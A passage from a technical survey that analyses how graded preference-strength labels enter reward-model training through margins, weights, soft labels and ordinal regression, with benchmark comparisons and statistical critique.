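| All annotations | 0.489 |
| After removing outlying labels and widely spread pairs | 0.843 |
| After also removing pairs that average 0 | 0.878 |

Filtering of this kind raises kappa by construction, because it removes disagreements between annotators. If five people answer −3, −1, 1, 1 and 2, the average squared difference between two answers is 8. Keeping only the three closest answers, 1, 1 and 2, lowers it to 0.67. The raw figure of 0.489 is therefore the better measure of how much annotators agree when they work alone.

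The two filters on pairs also act only on direction, because together they keep a pair exactly when its three retained annotators agree on which answer is better. If they agree, their labels never differ by more than 2 and never average 0, so the pair passes both filters. If they disagree, their labels either differ by more than 2 or consist of −1s and 1s, whose average rounds to 0, so one of the filters removes the pair.

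Agreement on which response is better is enough to produce a high kappa. If annotators always picked the same winner but chose among the three strengths at random, kappa would be 0.86 when distances are computed from the numeric codes, or 0.77 when the six options are treated as evenly spaced. The final kappa of 0.878 is therefore weak evidence that annotators agree about strength.

The filtering improved the reward model. When NVIDIA put back the pairs with widely spread annotations, the RewardBench score of its best model before a final adjustment fell from 93.7 to 92.7, and to 92.3 when it also used all the annotations. But the filtering also removed disagreement about the winner within each pair, so a Bradley-Terry model can learn the size of a gap only from similar pairs with opposite winners.

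### The correlation between comparisons and ratings

The comparison labels have a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. That is not enough to show that both scales measure the same quantity in equal steps, because coding the three preference strengths as 1, 2, 3 and as 1, 3, 10 gives values that have a correlation of 0.94 with each other across the six labels (three strengths in each direction).

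The ratings and preference strength labels aren't independent either. Annotators rated the two answers one after the other, and NVIDIA chose this procedure partly so that a much better answer would get a much higher rating. Someone who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 1 is unlikely to call the first "slightly better", so the correlation partly reflects annotators' consistency with their own ratings.

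Even if each rating point were an equal amount of helpfulness, the published figures would not determine the spacing of the labels. The ratings differed by one point in 58% of slight preferences and by 3 or 4 points in 93% of strong preferences. If the ratings never contradicted the comparison, the average difference for slight preferences would be about 0.6 points with equal ratings in all the other cases, and 1.4 with a difference of 2 in all of them. For strong preferences, the average would be between 2.8 and 3.9. "Much better" could therefore represent a difference in helpfulness anywhere from 2 to nearly 7 times as large as "slightly better".

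Annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings. This is good evidence that comparisons detect differences too small for a five-point rating to register. The ratings are therefore too coarse to check the preference labels precisely, since a rating difference of 0 covers both real ties and small but repeatable gaps. The ratings and comparisons look like related ordinal judgments from the same people.

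### Regression on the ratings

Ratings can also train a reward model directly, without any comparison. The model predicts the rating of a single answer, and the loss is the squared error:

loss = (r − rating)²

If the network gives the same reward to four answers rated 2, 3, 3 and 4, the loss is lowest when that reward is 3, the average rating. The difference between two rewards is then a difference between average ratings. Unlike a Bradley-Terry gap, this difference stays finite even when all annotators agree.

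Regression also puts answers to all prompts on a common scale, where 4 means perfectly helpful. Bradley-Terry scores have no such fixed reference point. NVIDIA trained *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward* with the strength-weighted loss, and the model's scores for RewardBench answers ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. In the model card, NVIDIA warns against comparing scores across prompts.

However, the rewards are based on rating codes treated as amounts, so which of two rewards is higher can depend on how the ratings are coded, as it did with the two assistants' averages.

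### What a weight does to the gap

For the comparisons, NVIDIA proposed a scaled loss, which multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by a weight w:

loss = −w log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Each pair's loss is multiplied by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Wang, Bukharin and colleagues point out that this resembles showing the model pairs with stronger preferences more often.

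Consider again a large group of pairs that the network can't tell apart, where a share p of annotators prefer type A and every label has the same weight. If A leads by d, the average loss is

L(d) = −w [p log σ(d) + (1 − p) log σ(−d)]

The slope of the weighted loss is w(σ(d) − p), where w is the weight, d is the reward gap and p is the agreement rate. The slope is zero when σ(d) = p, so the weight doesn't change the best-fitting gap. With 80% agreement, that gap is 1.39 whether every label is "slightly better" or every label is "much better". A margin of 3 would widen the gap to 4.10.

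Weights change the best-fitting gap only when the people who prefer each response choose different strength labels. Suppose seven people say that A is slightly better and three say that B is much better. If "slightly better" has a weight of 1 and "much better" a weight of 3, A's total is 7 and B's is 9. The fitted gap is log(7/9), or −0.25, which puts B ahead. Without weights, it would be log(7/3), or 0.85 in A's favour. The ranking flips because "much better" has more than 7/3 times the weight of "slightly better". If its weight were 2, A would stay ahead.

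The scaled loss therefore treats strength as a number of votes, so a minority with strong preferences can outvote a majority with mild ones. A developer may want this if the minority has spotted a serious error. But the resulting gap is the log-odds of a weighted vote, so it is still infinite when everyone agrees, however mild their preference.

In practice, training stops before the gaps reach their best-fitting values, and NVIDIA made only one pass through the comparisons. If each pair had its own adjustable gap, starting at 0 and growing in proportion to the slope of the loss, the gap for a pair with weight 3 would at first grow three times as fast as the gap for a pair with weight 1. When the lighter pair's gap reached 1.5, the heavier pair's would be 2.6, and after long training the difference would be about 1.1, the logarithm of 3. So strong labels can produce wider gaps, but the ratio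 between the gaps depends on when training stops.

NVIDIA argued that its scaled loss treats correct predictions more sensibly than the margin loss does. If the model already scores a "much better" answer 1 point above the other answer, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. The team worried that such a high margin loss could drive the model away from a correct prediction. But training depends on the slope of the loss, not its value, and for this pair both losses push the model to widen the gap in the right direction.

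| Current lead of the chosen answer | Push from plain loss | Push with a margin of 3 | Push with a weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

At a lead of 1, the two losses have about the same gradient. They differ most on pairs that the model ranks badly wrong, where the weight triples the gradient, and on pairs that it already separates well, where the margin keeps widening the lead and the weight has little effect. The scaled loss therefore mainly corrects the order of pairs with strong preferences.

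Weighting by strength also lets differences in how people use the labels affect the loss. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a later NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 comparisons, "better" was the typical label for general, science and coding prompts, while judgments of prompts in languages other than English clustered around a tie (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). One company supplied the annotations for the first three groups, and another supplied those for the multilingual prompts. The researchers suggested that the first company might train its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts might be easier. If training is the cause, the scaled loss gives the first company's annotators more influence for the same differences in quality.

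### Comparing the losses

NVIDIA trained 70-billion-parameter reward models with all three losses, with the preference strengths 1, 2 and 3 serving as either the margins or the weights. One set started from an ordinary language model and another from a model that had already learned to predict the helpfulness ratings. These are their RewardBench scores.

| Loss | From a language model | From the regression model |
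|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss performed best both times. The regression model had scored 93.0 before any training on comparisons, and only the scaled loss improved on that. Extrapolating the change in the model's weights then raised the best score to 94.1.

In the first column, the scaled loss leads mainly because of difficult chat comparisons, one of RewardBench's four categories, where it scored 83.5, compared with 80.3 for the plain loss and 78.5 for the margin loss. The plain loss did best on reasoning and the margin loss on safety.

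A lead of about one point is only weak evidence. RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons, so sampling error on a score near 93 is roughly half a point, and NVIDIA reported no repeated runs. For each loss, it tried three learning rates, saved several versions of the model and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. It did this for every loss, but each score still depends partly on luck. After learning that 42 training prompts overlapped with the benchmark, NVIDIA removed them and retrained the best model, which scored 93.3 instead of 93.7, a drop of more than half its lead over the margin loss.

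RewardBench has since lost credibility. Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the scaled loss in 2025, citing the earlier result, but called RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the best reward models. Scores were close to the ceiling, and some of the preferred responses could be identified from superficial cues, such as the formatting of maths answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages because of known data contamination. In a later comparison that also used newer data, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, found that whether the margin or the scaled loss performed better depended on the base model.

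The losses were harder to tell apart when NVIDIA used them to train language models. It built a version of DPO from each loss and tested the resulting models on three benchmarks judged by a version of GPT-4.

| DPO loss | MT Bench (1 to 10) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Margin | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Scaled | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |

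NVIDIA concluded that the scaled version performed best. But the standard error on AlpacaEval is about 1.7 points, and the 95% intervals on Arena Hard extend almost 3 points on either side, so those two columns give no reason to prefer any of the losses. On Arena Hard, all three models scored below the model they started from.

Comparing the losses through reinforcement learning would have been a better test, since reinforcement learning uses the sizes of reward differences. NVIDIA's run with the REINFORCE algorithm raised the Arena Hard score to 85.0, which shows that the rewards were useful for training. But every main run used the same reward model, the adjusted one with a RewardBench score of 94.1, so the runs don't show whether rewards from the plain or margin loss would have worked as well.

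### Reliable labels or measured distances

Weighting the loss by preference strength could improve accuracy even if the strength labels carry no information about how much better one response is than the other. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues note that annotators make more mistakes on close pairs than on lopsided ones. Giving close pairs less weight therefore reduces the influence of wrong labels. For this purpose, the labels only need to sort pairs by reliability, and any weights that rise with strength might work.

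A developer could test whether strength weights help only by favoring pairs with reliable labels, rather than by capturing how much better one response is. The test would weight each pair by how well its annotators agreed on the winner, ignoring the strength they reported. If accuracy rose as much as it did with strength weights, the strength labels would have added nothing beyond reliability. A second control would randomly reassign the weights among pairs. NVIDIA reported neither experiment.

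Accuracy can't show whether strength labels give a reward model magnitude information either, because it doesn't measure the size of the gaps between rewards. On RewardBench, the helpfulness regression model scored 93.0, and the model trained from a language model with the scaled loss scored 92.7. But a reward gap of 2 means two rating points in the regression model, while in the scaled model it reflects the weighted votes and the length of training.

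### Changing the weights to 1, 3 and 10

INF trained its reward model, INF-ORM, with the scaled loss on strength labels from GPT-4o instead of people. It replaced the weights 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 3 and 10 and reported better performance, but published no scores comparing the two sets. INF-ORM topped RewardBench in December 2024 with a score of 95.1. INF had also enlarged the layer that outputs the reward and merged two trained models, so the ranking is weak evidence about the effect of the weights.

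The new weights matter a lot when labels conflict. In the example with seven mild votes for A and three strong votes for B, B's lead grows from 0.25 to 1.46. One "much better" label now outweighs nine "slightly better" labels, whereas before it only tied with three.

Some independent evidence suggests that GPT-4o's labels were useful. INF had added them to an existing set of about 80,000 pairs from the Skywork project, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues later trained the same base model on each version. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, the model scored 76.3% when trained on the INF-ORM version and 73.6% when trained on the Skywork version. That comparison doesn't test one set of weights against another. INF chose 10 because it seemed to work better, and a developer with other data or another benchmark could choose 5 or 20 and still be consistent with the labels.

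## Soft labels that turn strength words into probabilities

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter et al., 2024) describes a reward model trained with a target probability for each strength label, instead of a margin or a weight. The labels are the same four grades that Meta used for Llama 2. When an annotator calls an answer "significantly better", the model learns to predict a 95% chance that people prefer it. The target is 85% for "better", 75% for "slightly better" and 65% for "negligibly better". Apple chose these values itself and lists them in an appendix without explaining the choice.

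A soft label is a target between 0 and 1. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines it as an estimate of the true preference probability. A developer could get this estimate from votes, so that if 7 of 10 annotators choose A, the soft label for A is 0.7. Apple's soft labels instead come from one annotator's choice of strength word.

### A finite target

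If p is the target and d is the chosen answer's current lead, the loss is

loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

With p = 1, the soft-label loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The slope with respect to the lead d is σ(d) − p, so the best-fitting lead is log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the target. Suppose an annotator calls an answer "slightly better", which sets a target of 75%, but the answer already leads by 3, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 95%. The soft-label loss narrows the gap, while a margin or a scaled loss would still widen it. A single label therefore determines the size of a gap, even when no annotators disagree.

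| Label | Apple's target | Implied reward difference | Llama 2's large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 95% | 2.94 | 3 |
| Better | 85% | 1.73 | 2 |
| Slightly better | 75% | 1.10 | 1 |
| Negligibly better | 65% | 0.62 | 0 |

The last two columns look alike, but training aims for the distances, whereas the margins shift the loss. The spacing also differs. Apple's probabilities fall in equal steps of 10 percentage points, while the distances fall by 1.21, then 0.64, then 0.48. The distance for "negligibly better" is more than half the distance for "slightly better", whereas Llama 2 gave "negligibly better" a margin of zero.

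The implied reward difference for the strongest label depends heavily on the probability assigned to it, which is hard to choose by intuition. If Apple had picked 99% instead of 95% for "significantly better", the implied difference would have been 4.60, which is 4.2 times that of "slightly better" instead of 2.7 times.

These sizes mattered in Apple's training because Apple used reinforcement learning that credited each answer with its reward minus the average reward of other answers to the same prompt. Gunter and colleagues report that soft labels worked better than Llama 2's margin, but they give no figures.

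Apple's annotators also graded each answer separately for truthfulness, harmlessness, length and how well it followed instructions. The reward model learned to predict these grades as categories, so Apple didn't have to treat them as amounts. Apple again combined a preference loss with separate grades in its next report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025).

### What "slightly" would have to mean

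Apple's conversion treats "slightly better" as a measure of how often people would choose the answer. Thurstone's unit was also based on how often people confuse two items, but he measured this from repeated choices, which Apple's conversion lacks. The phrase could equally describe the size of an improvement. An annotator may reasonably say that correcting a spelling mistake makes an answer slightly better, even though 99% of people would choose the corrected version. The log-odds of that choice are 4.60, but the soft label sets a target of 1.10. Afsharrad and colleagues, who use soft labels as a baseline for their own method, object that such losses include no model of how people pick strength words.

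A developer could test the assumption by collecting new judgments on the pairs under each label. For example, they could take 1,000 pairs that one annotator had labelled "slightly better" and ask a new person to judge each pair. If 75% is the right figure, about 750 of the new people should choose the same answer as the original annotator, give or take 27.

Nobody appears to have published this count. NVIDIA summarised the agreement among its HelpSteer2 annotators in one statistic for the whole dataset. Meta broke down the accuracy of its Llama 2 reward models by label, but those figures reflect both the annotators' inconsistency and the models' errors.

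Measuring the share for each pair takes many more judgments. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that when the true share is between 30% and 70%, estimating it to within 10 points takes 28 to 97 judgments, depending on the confidence required. They call that workload unacceptable. Instead, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each and sorted the pairs by the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on over half of the pairs in the fifth with the widest gaps, and on under 40% of those in the fifth with the narrowest. Wider reward gaps therefore went with more consistent judgments from GPT-4, but the experiment didn't involve strength words.

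### The unbiasedness condition

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, state precisely what soft labels need. Let Z be the number attached to an annotator's label, from 0 (B is better) to 1 (A is better). For every pair, the average of Z over annotators must equal the share of the population that prefers A:

E[Z] = P(A preferred to B)

They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a competition that Francis Galton described in 1907. The average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was 1,197 pounds, one pound below its actual weight. The analogy is loose, because the competitors guessed in pounds, while annotators choose words that a developer converts to numbers.

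If the condition holds, finer labels reduce noise. Suppose 75% of people prefer A. Each binary label is 1 or 0, so estimating the 0.75 requires averaging many labels. If every annotator marks "slightly better" and the label is coded as 0.75, one label is enough. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels never raise the learning problem's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a set of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new data. The theorem doesn't establish how large the benefit is.

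They also prove that all labels meeting the condition give the same average loss over the whole population. With unlimited data, graded and binary labels would therefore lead to the same reward model. On this theory, strength words help a developer learn how consistently people choose one response over another from fewer examples, but they add no information about importance.

When the condition fails, more data doesn't remove the error. Suppose people split 75 to 25 in favour of A, and everyone marks their choice "slightly better". With Apple's values, A's average target is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. A network trained on many such pairs would learn a gap of 0.51, less than half of the correct 1.10. Binary labels would have given the correct gap, but soft labels count the disagreement twice, once in the target and again in the opposing votes.

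Recalibrating the word would make this worse. In the same example, a second annotator agrees with the first 62.5% of the time, so the repeat test would suggest a target of 62.5% for "slightly better". Training on that target would shrink the gap to 0.25. If people split in the same proportions whether or not they can grade, the condition holds only when the minority uses weaker words than the majority. In a 75–25 split, the majority's labels could average 0.9 and the minority's 0.7 in favour of their own choice. Apple's values also can't meet the condition for any pair on which more than 95% of people agree, because no label goes above 95%.

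A direct test would give the same pairs to two panels, one choosing a winner and the other grading the strength of their preference. With 200 pairs and 100 people per panel, the test would require 40,000 judgments, about 3% of the number Meta collected for Llama 2.

Liu and colleagues suggest rewriting the annotation guidelines so that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. This would give the label a definite meaning, but annotators would then be forecasting public opinion. Liu and colleagues didn't test the wording on annotators.

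Their experiments used simulated labels. A 27-billion-parameter reward model gave a probability for each pair, and they drew labels at several levels of detail from these probabilities, which guaranteed that the condition held. They then trained two small reward models on each kind of label, five times each, and tested them on RewardBench.

| Simulated labels | 1-billion-parameter Llama | 2-billion-parameter Gemma |
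|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie option. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, even exact probabilities added about half a point or less.

The simulation also made graded labels much cleaner than real ones. For a pair with a true share of 75%, the binary labels favoured the worse answer a quarter of the time. The five-level labels were "slightly better" five times in six and a tie otherwise, so they never favoured the worse answer. Human graders contradict one another, as they did in HelpSteer2. The experiment shows that small reward models learn faster from a larger model's probabilities, but it does not establish whether people's strength words contain such probabilities.

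### Margin Matching Preference Optimization

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, calculate the target from a numerical quality gap instead of choosing one for each word:

p = σ(γm)

Here m is the gap between the two answers' quality scores and γ is a scaling constant. The log-odds of this target are γm, so the method trains the reward difference to be proportional to the quality gap. A gap of 4 should produce twice the reward difference of a gap of 2. The method explicitly treats the scores as cardinal, so the reward magnitudes can only be as accurate as the scores.

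The unit, set by γ, is a tuning choice. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings of answers from 1 to 10 and set γ to 0.5 for reward models. When they trained language models directly with a version of DPO, they set it to 1.1 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.2 for a 2-billion-parameter one. A two-point difference in GPT-4's ratings therefore stood for a 73%, 90% or 99% preference, depending on which model they were training. The ratings were the same in all three cases, so γ can't measure how consistently anyone prefers the better answer.

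Their human feedback came from Reddit, where m was the difference in net votes between two replies to a post. Nobody graded how much better one reply was. With γ at 0.3, a lead of 2 votes gives a target of 65%, whether the scores are 142 and 140 or 3 and 1. In the quarter of the original data with the largest leads (27 votes or more), the target exceeds 99.9%, so those labels are effectively binary.

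The next table gives scores on MT-bench, a chat test that GPT-4 marks from 1 to 10.

| Model and feedback | Before preference training | DPO | Margin matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, GPT-4 ratings | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 ratings | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| 2 billion parameters, Reddit votes | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| 7 billion parameters, Reddit votes | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

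The gains were small with AI feedback and much larger with human votes, where ordinary DPO made the bigger model worse than it was at the start. For each model, Kim and colleagues reported the saved version that scored highest on MT-bench, so the small gains are especially uncertain.

They tested reward models only on the GPT-4 ratings. With soft labels, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 63.6% to 65.7% for the smaller model and from 73.3% to 74.6% for the larger one, although the larger model lost 6 points on reasoning. In best-of-N sampling, answers chosen by the ordinary reward models stopped improving after 64 candidates, while those chosen by the soft-label models were still improving at 256.

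In a separate check on the 7-billion-parameter language models trained on GPT-4's ratings, the margin-matching model's predicted probabilities matched its accuracy more closely than the DPO model's matched its own. This is good evidence that the margin-matching model is better calibrated to choices, but it doesn't establish that a reward difference of 2 represents twice the quality gap of a difference of 1.

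### Damping overconfidence

Soft labels could help even without conveying any information about strength. An ordinary label sets a target of 100%, so a network that has memorised its training pairs keeps widening their reward gaps, including those of mislabelled pairs. Giving every pair a target of 90%, a form of label smoothing that uses no strength labels, would stop each gap at 2.20.

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how severe overconfidence can be. They trained the Gemma model on 32,768 pairs and measured its loss against the larger model's probabilities. Predicting 50% for every pair would give a loss of 0.69. Without ties in the training data, the model's loss was 6.48. When ties made up a quarter of the training pairs, the loss fell to 0.60, while accuracy on held-out pairs rose by only about one percentage point. The ties had mostly corrected the sizes of the gaps,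 even though a tie is the only label that carries no information about how strong a preference is.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) examined which pairs benefit from soft labels. It estimated preference strength from binary choices alone, by training ten reward models on the same choices in different random orders and averaging the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average favoured the answer the annotator had rejected. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 96% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest averages, 54% of those near zero and 16% of the 500 with the lowest.

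They then trained reward models on separate slices of the data. On the strongest tenth, the ordinary loss on the training pairs quickly fell to nearly zero while the loss on new pairs rose. Soft labels prevented this and improved accuracy considerably, whereas a margin alone helped only a little. Soft labels also helped on the most negative tenth, where most of the human labels were probably wrong, but had almost no effect on ambiguous pairs.

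This pattern fits damping well. Pairs in the strongest tenth are all strong, so grading them adds little information, but a network most easily becomes overconfident on them. Wang and colleagues also found that reversing the suspect labels, without soft targets or margins, was enough to make later reinforcement learning more stable.

*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, gives each pair a soft label of σ(μ), where μ is the pair's reward difference averaged over ten models. Training then moves the new model's reward difference towards μ. If μ is negative, the target is below 50%, which partly reverses the pair's label. The method improved the final language models, but annotators' strength words can't explain the improvement because μ comes entirely from binary choices.

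Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence that damping isn't the whole explanation. They applied uniform label smoothing to the 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4's ratings, and it scored 7.12 on MT-bench at both smoothing levels, compared with 7.40 for ordinary DPO and 7.53 for margin matching. Removing pairs with small rating gaps also lowered the score, to between 6.93 and 7.07. So targets that varied with the ratings did better than a single softened target or a filter. But Kim and colleagues didn't report uniform smoothing on the Reddit votes, where the labels were noisier and margin matching had gained the most.

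## Ordinal regression that learns the distance between strength levels

Margins, weights and soft labels all require a developer to decide in advance how much each strength label should count. Afsharrad and colleagues estimate this from data instead. They treat the labels as ordered categories and learn thresholds on the reward difference during training. Each threshold marks the point where annotators move from one label to the next. Developers don't have to choose a number for each label, but the learned distances still depend on an assumption about noise and, in practice, on a penalty that the developer sets.

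### From a reward difference to seven labels

HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, the two NVIDIA datasets that the team used, have three strengths in each direction plus a tie. The model assumes that an annotator perceives the reward difference s = r_A − r_B with some random noise, then picks the label whose interval contains the perceived value. If the noise follows a logistic curve with a scale of 1, this is the ordered logit model:

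P(A preferred at strength k or above) = σ(s − ζ_k)

Here ζ_k is the threshold where strength k begins. Replacing s with −s gives the probabilities for B, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. The probability of a single label is the difference between two neighbouring values, for example σ(s − ζ₁) − σ(s − ζ₂) for "A slightly better".

Take thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and a reward difference of 1.

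| Label | Perceived difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | Above 3 | 11.9% |
| A better | 1.5 to 3 | 25.8% |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24.5% |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 19.5% |
| B slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 10.7% |
| B better | −3 to −1.5 | 5.8% |
| B much better | Below −3 | 1.8% |

Training adjusts the rewards and the thresholds together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. If every annotator calls A "slightly better", the best-fitting reward difference is 1, the middle of that interval. For "better" it is 2.25. Only unanimous "much better" labels push the difference to infinity, because the top interval has no upper end. So if everyone calls a spelling correction "slightly better", the reward difference can stay small, whereas a Bradley-Terry model would push it to infinity.

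Cattelan traces the use of this model for graded comparisons to a 1992 paper by Agresti, and fits a three-label version with a normal curve to the survey of Viennese students described earlier. The estimated threshold for stating a preference was 0.153, and London led Paris by 0.432. With these estimates, the model predicts that 61% of students prefer London, 11% have no preference and 28% prefer Paris. The actual figures were 61%, 9% and 30%.

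*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also uses ordered categories, but to rate the quality of each answer separately. Its basic training loss depends on the probability that the chosen answer's rating exceeds the rejected one's, so it uses only the order of the ratings and doesn't estimate the distances between strength levels.

### What fixes the unit

A developer who had only the probabilities in the table could work out the reward difference and the thresholds. Annotators favour A in 62.2% of judgments, so s − ζ₁ is the log-odds of 62.2%, or 0.5. They favour B in 18.2%, so s + ζ₁ is 1.5. The reward difference is therefore 1 and the lowest threshold is 0.5. The share of "much better" labels for A, 11.9%, has log-odds of −2, so the threshold for "much better" is 3. The threshold for "better" can be calculated in the same way.

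The fitted values already predict how common the two strongest labels for B should be, so those labels can serve as a check. A group of pairs with a different reward difference would provide more checks, because the same thresholds have to fit it too. This is the ordinal counterpart of Thurstone's additivity test. Afsharrad and colleagues don't report such a check.

Like Bradley-Terry scores, these distances are in units of noise. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the noise may differ between prompts, for instance because some tasks are unclear. If it does, binary choices reveal only the reward difference divided by the prompt's noise.

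Strength labels can help here if the thresholds are the same for every prompt. Suppose two poems have a true difference of 2 and twice the usual noise. With the thresholds above, 38% of annotators would call the better poem "much better" and 22% would favour the other one. At the usual noise, a difference large enough to produce 38% "much better" labels would leave only 5% favouring the other poem, so the extra noise could be detected from the labels. But if annotators also use wider thresholds for poems, doubling the differences, thresholds and noise on every poetry prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the unit can't be determined however many labels are collected.

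The ordered logit model of Afsharrad and colleagues uses one noise level and one set of thresholds for everyone. Khorasani and colleagues instead trained a network to estimate a scale for each prompt, between half and twice the typical value. They caution that this scale may reflect errors in their own models as well as human uncertainty. Their default margins still code the strengths as 1, 2 and 3. Thresholds can also differ between people. Cattelan describes product tests in which some participants used only part of the response scale, and models that gave groups of participants their own thresholds.

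The choice of a logistic curve matters less in this example. Using the shares in the table, the step from "better" to "much better" is 1.5 times as large as the step from "slightly better" to "better" under a logistic curve, and 1.4 times as large under a normal curve. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) avoids choosing a curve by estimating it from the data. The method alternates between fitting the scores and fitting the curve that converts score differences to win probabilities, requiring only that the curve never decrease. This improved predictions of football, baseball and tennis results. The method is less suited to preference data because most answers appear in only one comparison, whereas a tennis player meets many opponents.

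### Scores and thresholds that grow together

Noise in the labels can set the unit of reward only if the network can't place every training pair in the right interval. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that when it does, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss further. With a reward difference of 1 and thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5, the label "slightly better" has a probability of 24.5%. Multiplying everything by 10 raises that to 98.7%, which amounts to assuming that annotators are nearly noiseless.

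Conflicting labels on similar pairs would stop this growth, but a large network can memorise its training pairs and leave few conflicts. In a run on HelpSteer3 without a penalty on the thresholds, the thresholds and rewards kept growing throughout training. The team therefore added λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss, and both then settled. The best λ varied between 0.1 and 5 depending on the base model and dataset, and a stronger penalty produced slightly smaller rewards. The size of the rewards therefore depends partly on the choice of λ, and a reward difference of 2 in one of these models need not mean the same as a difference of 2 in another.

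The penalty can also change the ratio between steps. In a simplified example, the two responses in every pair are equally good and the annotators' true thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. If we average the loss over pairs and add the penalty with λ at 0.1, the best-fitting thresholds become about 0.23, 0.65 and 1.12. The upper step falls from 1.5 times the size of the lower one to 1.1 times. Real training would distort the steps differently, since the rewards can move too, but the example shows that the developer can still influence thresholds that are learned from data.

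Afsharrad and colleagues plot the thresholds over the course of training, but they don't publish the values or discuss whether the learned steps are equal. They report that the inner thresholds settled earlier than the outer ones. Under a weak penalty, the outer thresholds jumped suddenly several times, and the team excluded versions of the model saved during a jump.

Even exact values would not quite describe annotators' habits, because each label is a rounded average over people who could not choose a tie. The interval around zero therefore mostly represents pairs on which annotators disagreed about the winner. Averaging also removes some of the noise that sets the scale's unit.

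### Comparison with the hand-set losses

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared the symmetric ordered logit with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. The table gives the ordered logit's accuracy next to the best accuracy among the other three losses.

| Training data and base model | Ordinal, RM-Bench | Best other loss, RM-Bench | Ordinal, RewardBench | Best other loss, RewardBench |
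|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 65.1% | 65.7% (margin) | 84.3% | 80.2% (margin) |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 64.7% | 63.0% (scaled) | 77.9% | 80.0% (scaled) |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 63.7% | 62.7% (soft) | 76.8% | 80.7% (soft) |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 67.6% | 67.3% (scaled) | 80.7% | 80.5% (soft) |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 60.1% | 62.0% (margin) | 74.9% | 75.6% (scaled) |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 61.5% | 60.9% (margin) | 76.4% | 73.0% (scaled) |

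The ordinal model beats the best rival in 7 of the 12 comparisons. This is a demanding standard, since a developer wouldn't know in advance which rival loss would score highest. Averaged over the six settings, the ordinal model leads each rival by 1 to 4 points on RM-Bench and by 2 to 5 on RewardBench.

However, every result comes from a single random seed, so the results only suggest which way of using strength labels works best. They don't show whether using the labels helped, because the comparison includes no plain Bradley-Terry loss.

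The team also tried learning separate thresholds for the two directions, reasoning that people may weigh losses more heavily than gains. This did worse in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The reasoning was weak because "A is much better" and "B is much worse" are the same choice on the form. Only a bias towards an answer's position on the page could make the two sets of thresholds differ.

### Predicting strength labels on new pairs

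A reward model with thresholds can predict strength labels, and checking those predictions is a more direct test than checking whether it picks the winner. On 448 HelpSteer2 pairs held out from training, the ordinal model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. For comparison, the team trained models with the other three losses, froze them and then fitted thresholds. The best of these reached 16.1% and 48.7%.

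Two crude predictors provide a baseline for those figures. According to Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs have an average label of zero and 33% are "slightly better" in either direction. The published mean and standard deviation imply that about 28% are "better" and 17% "much better". If the test pairs have the same mix, the predictors would score as shown in the last two rows below.

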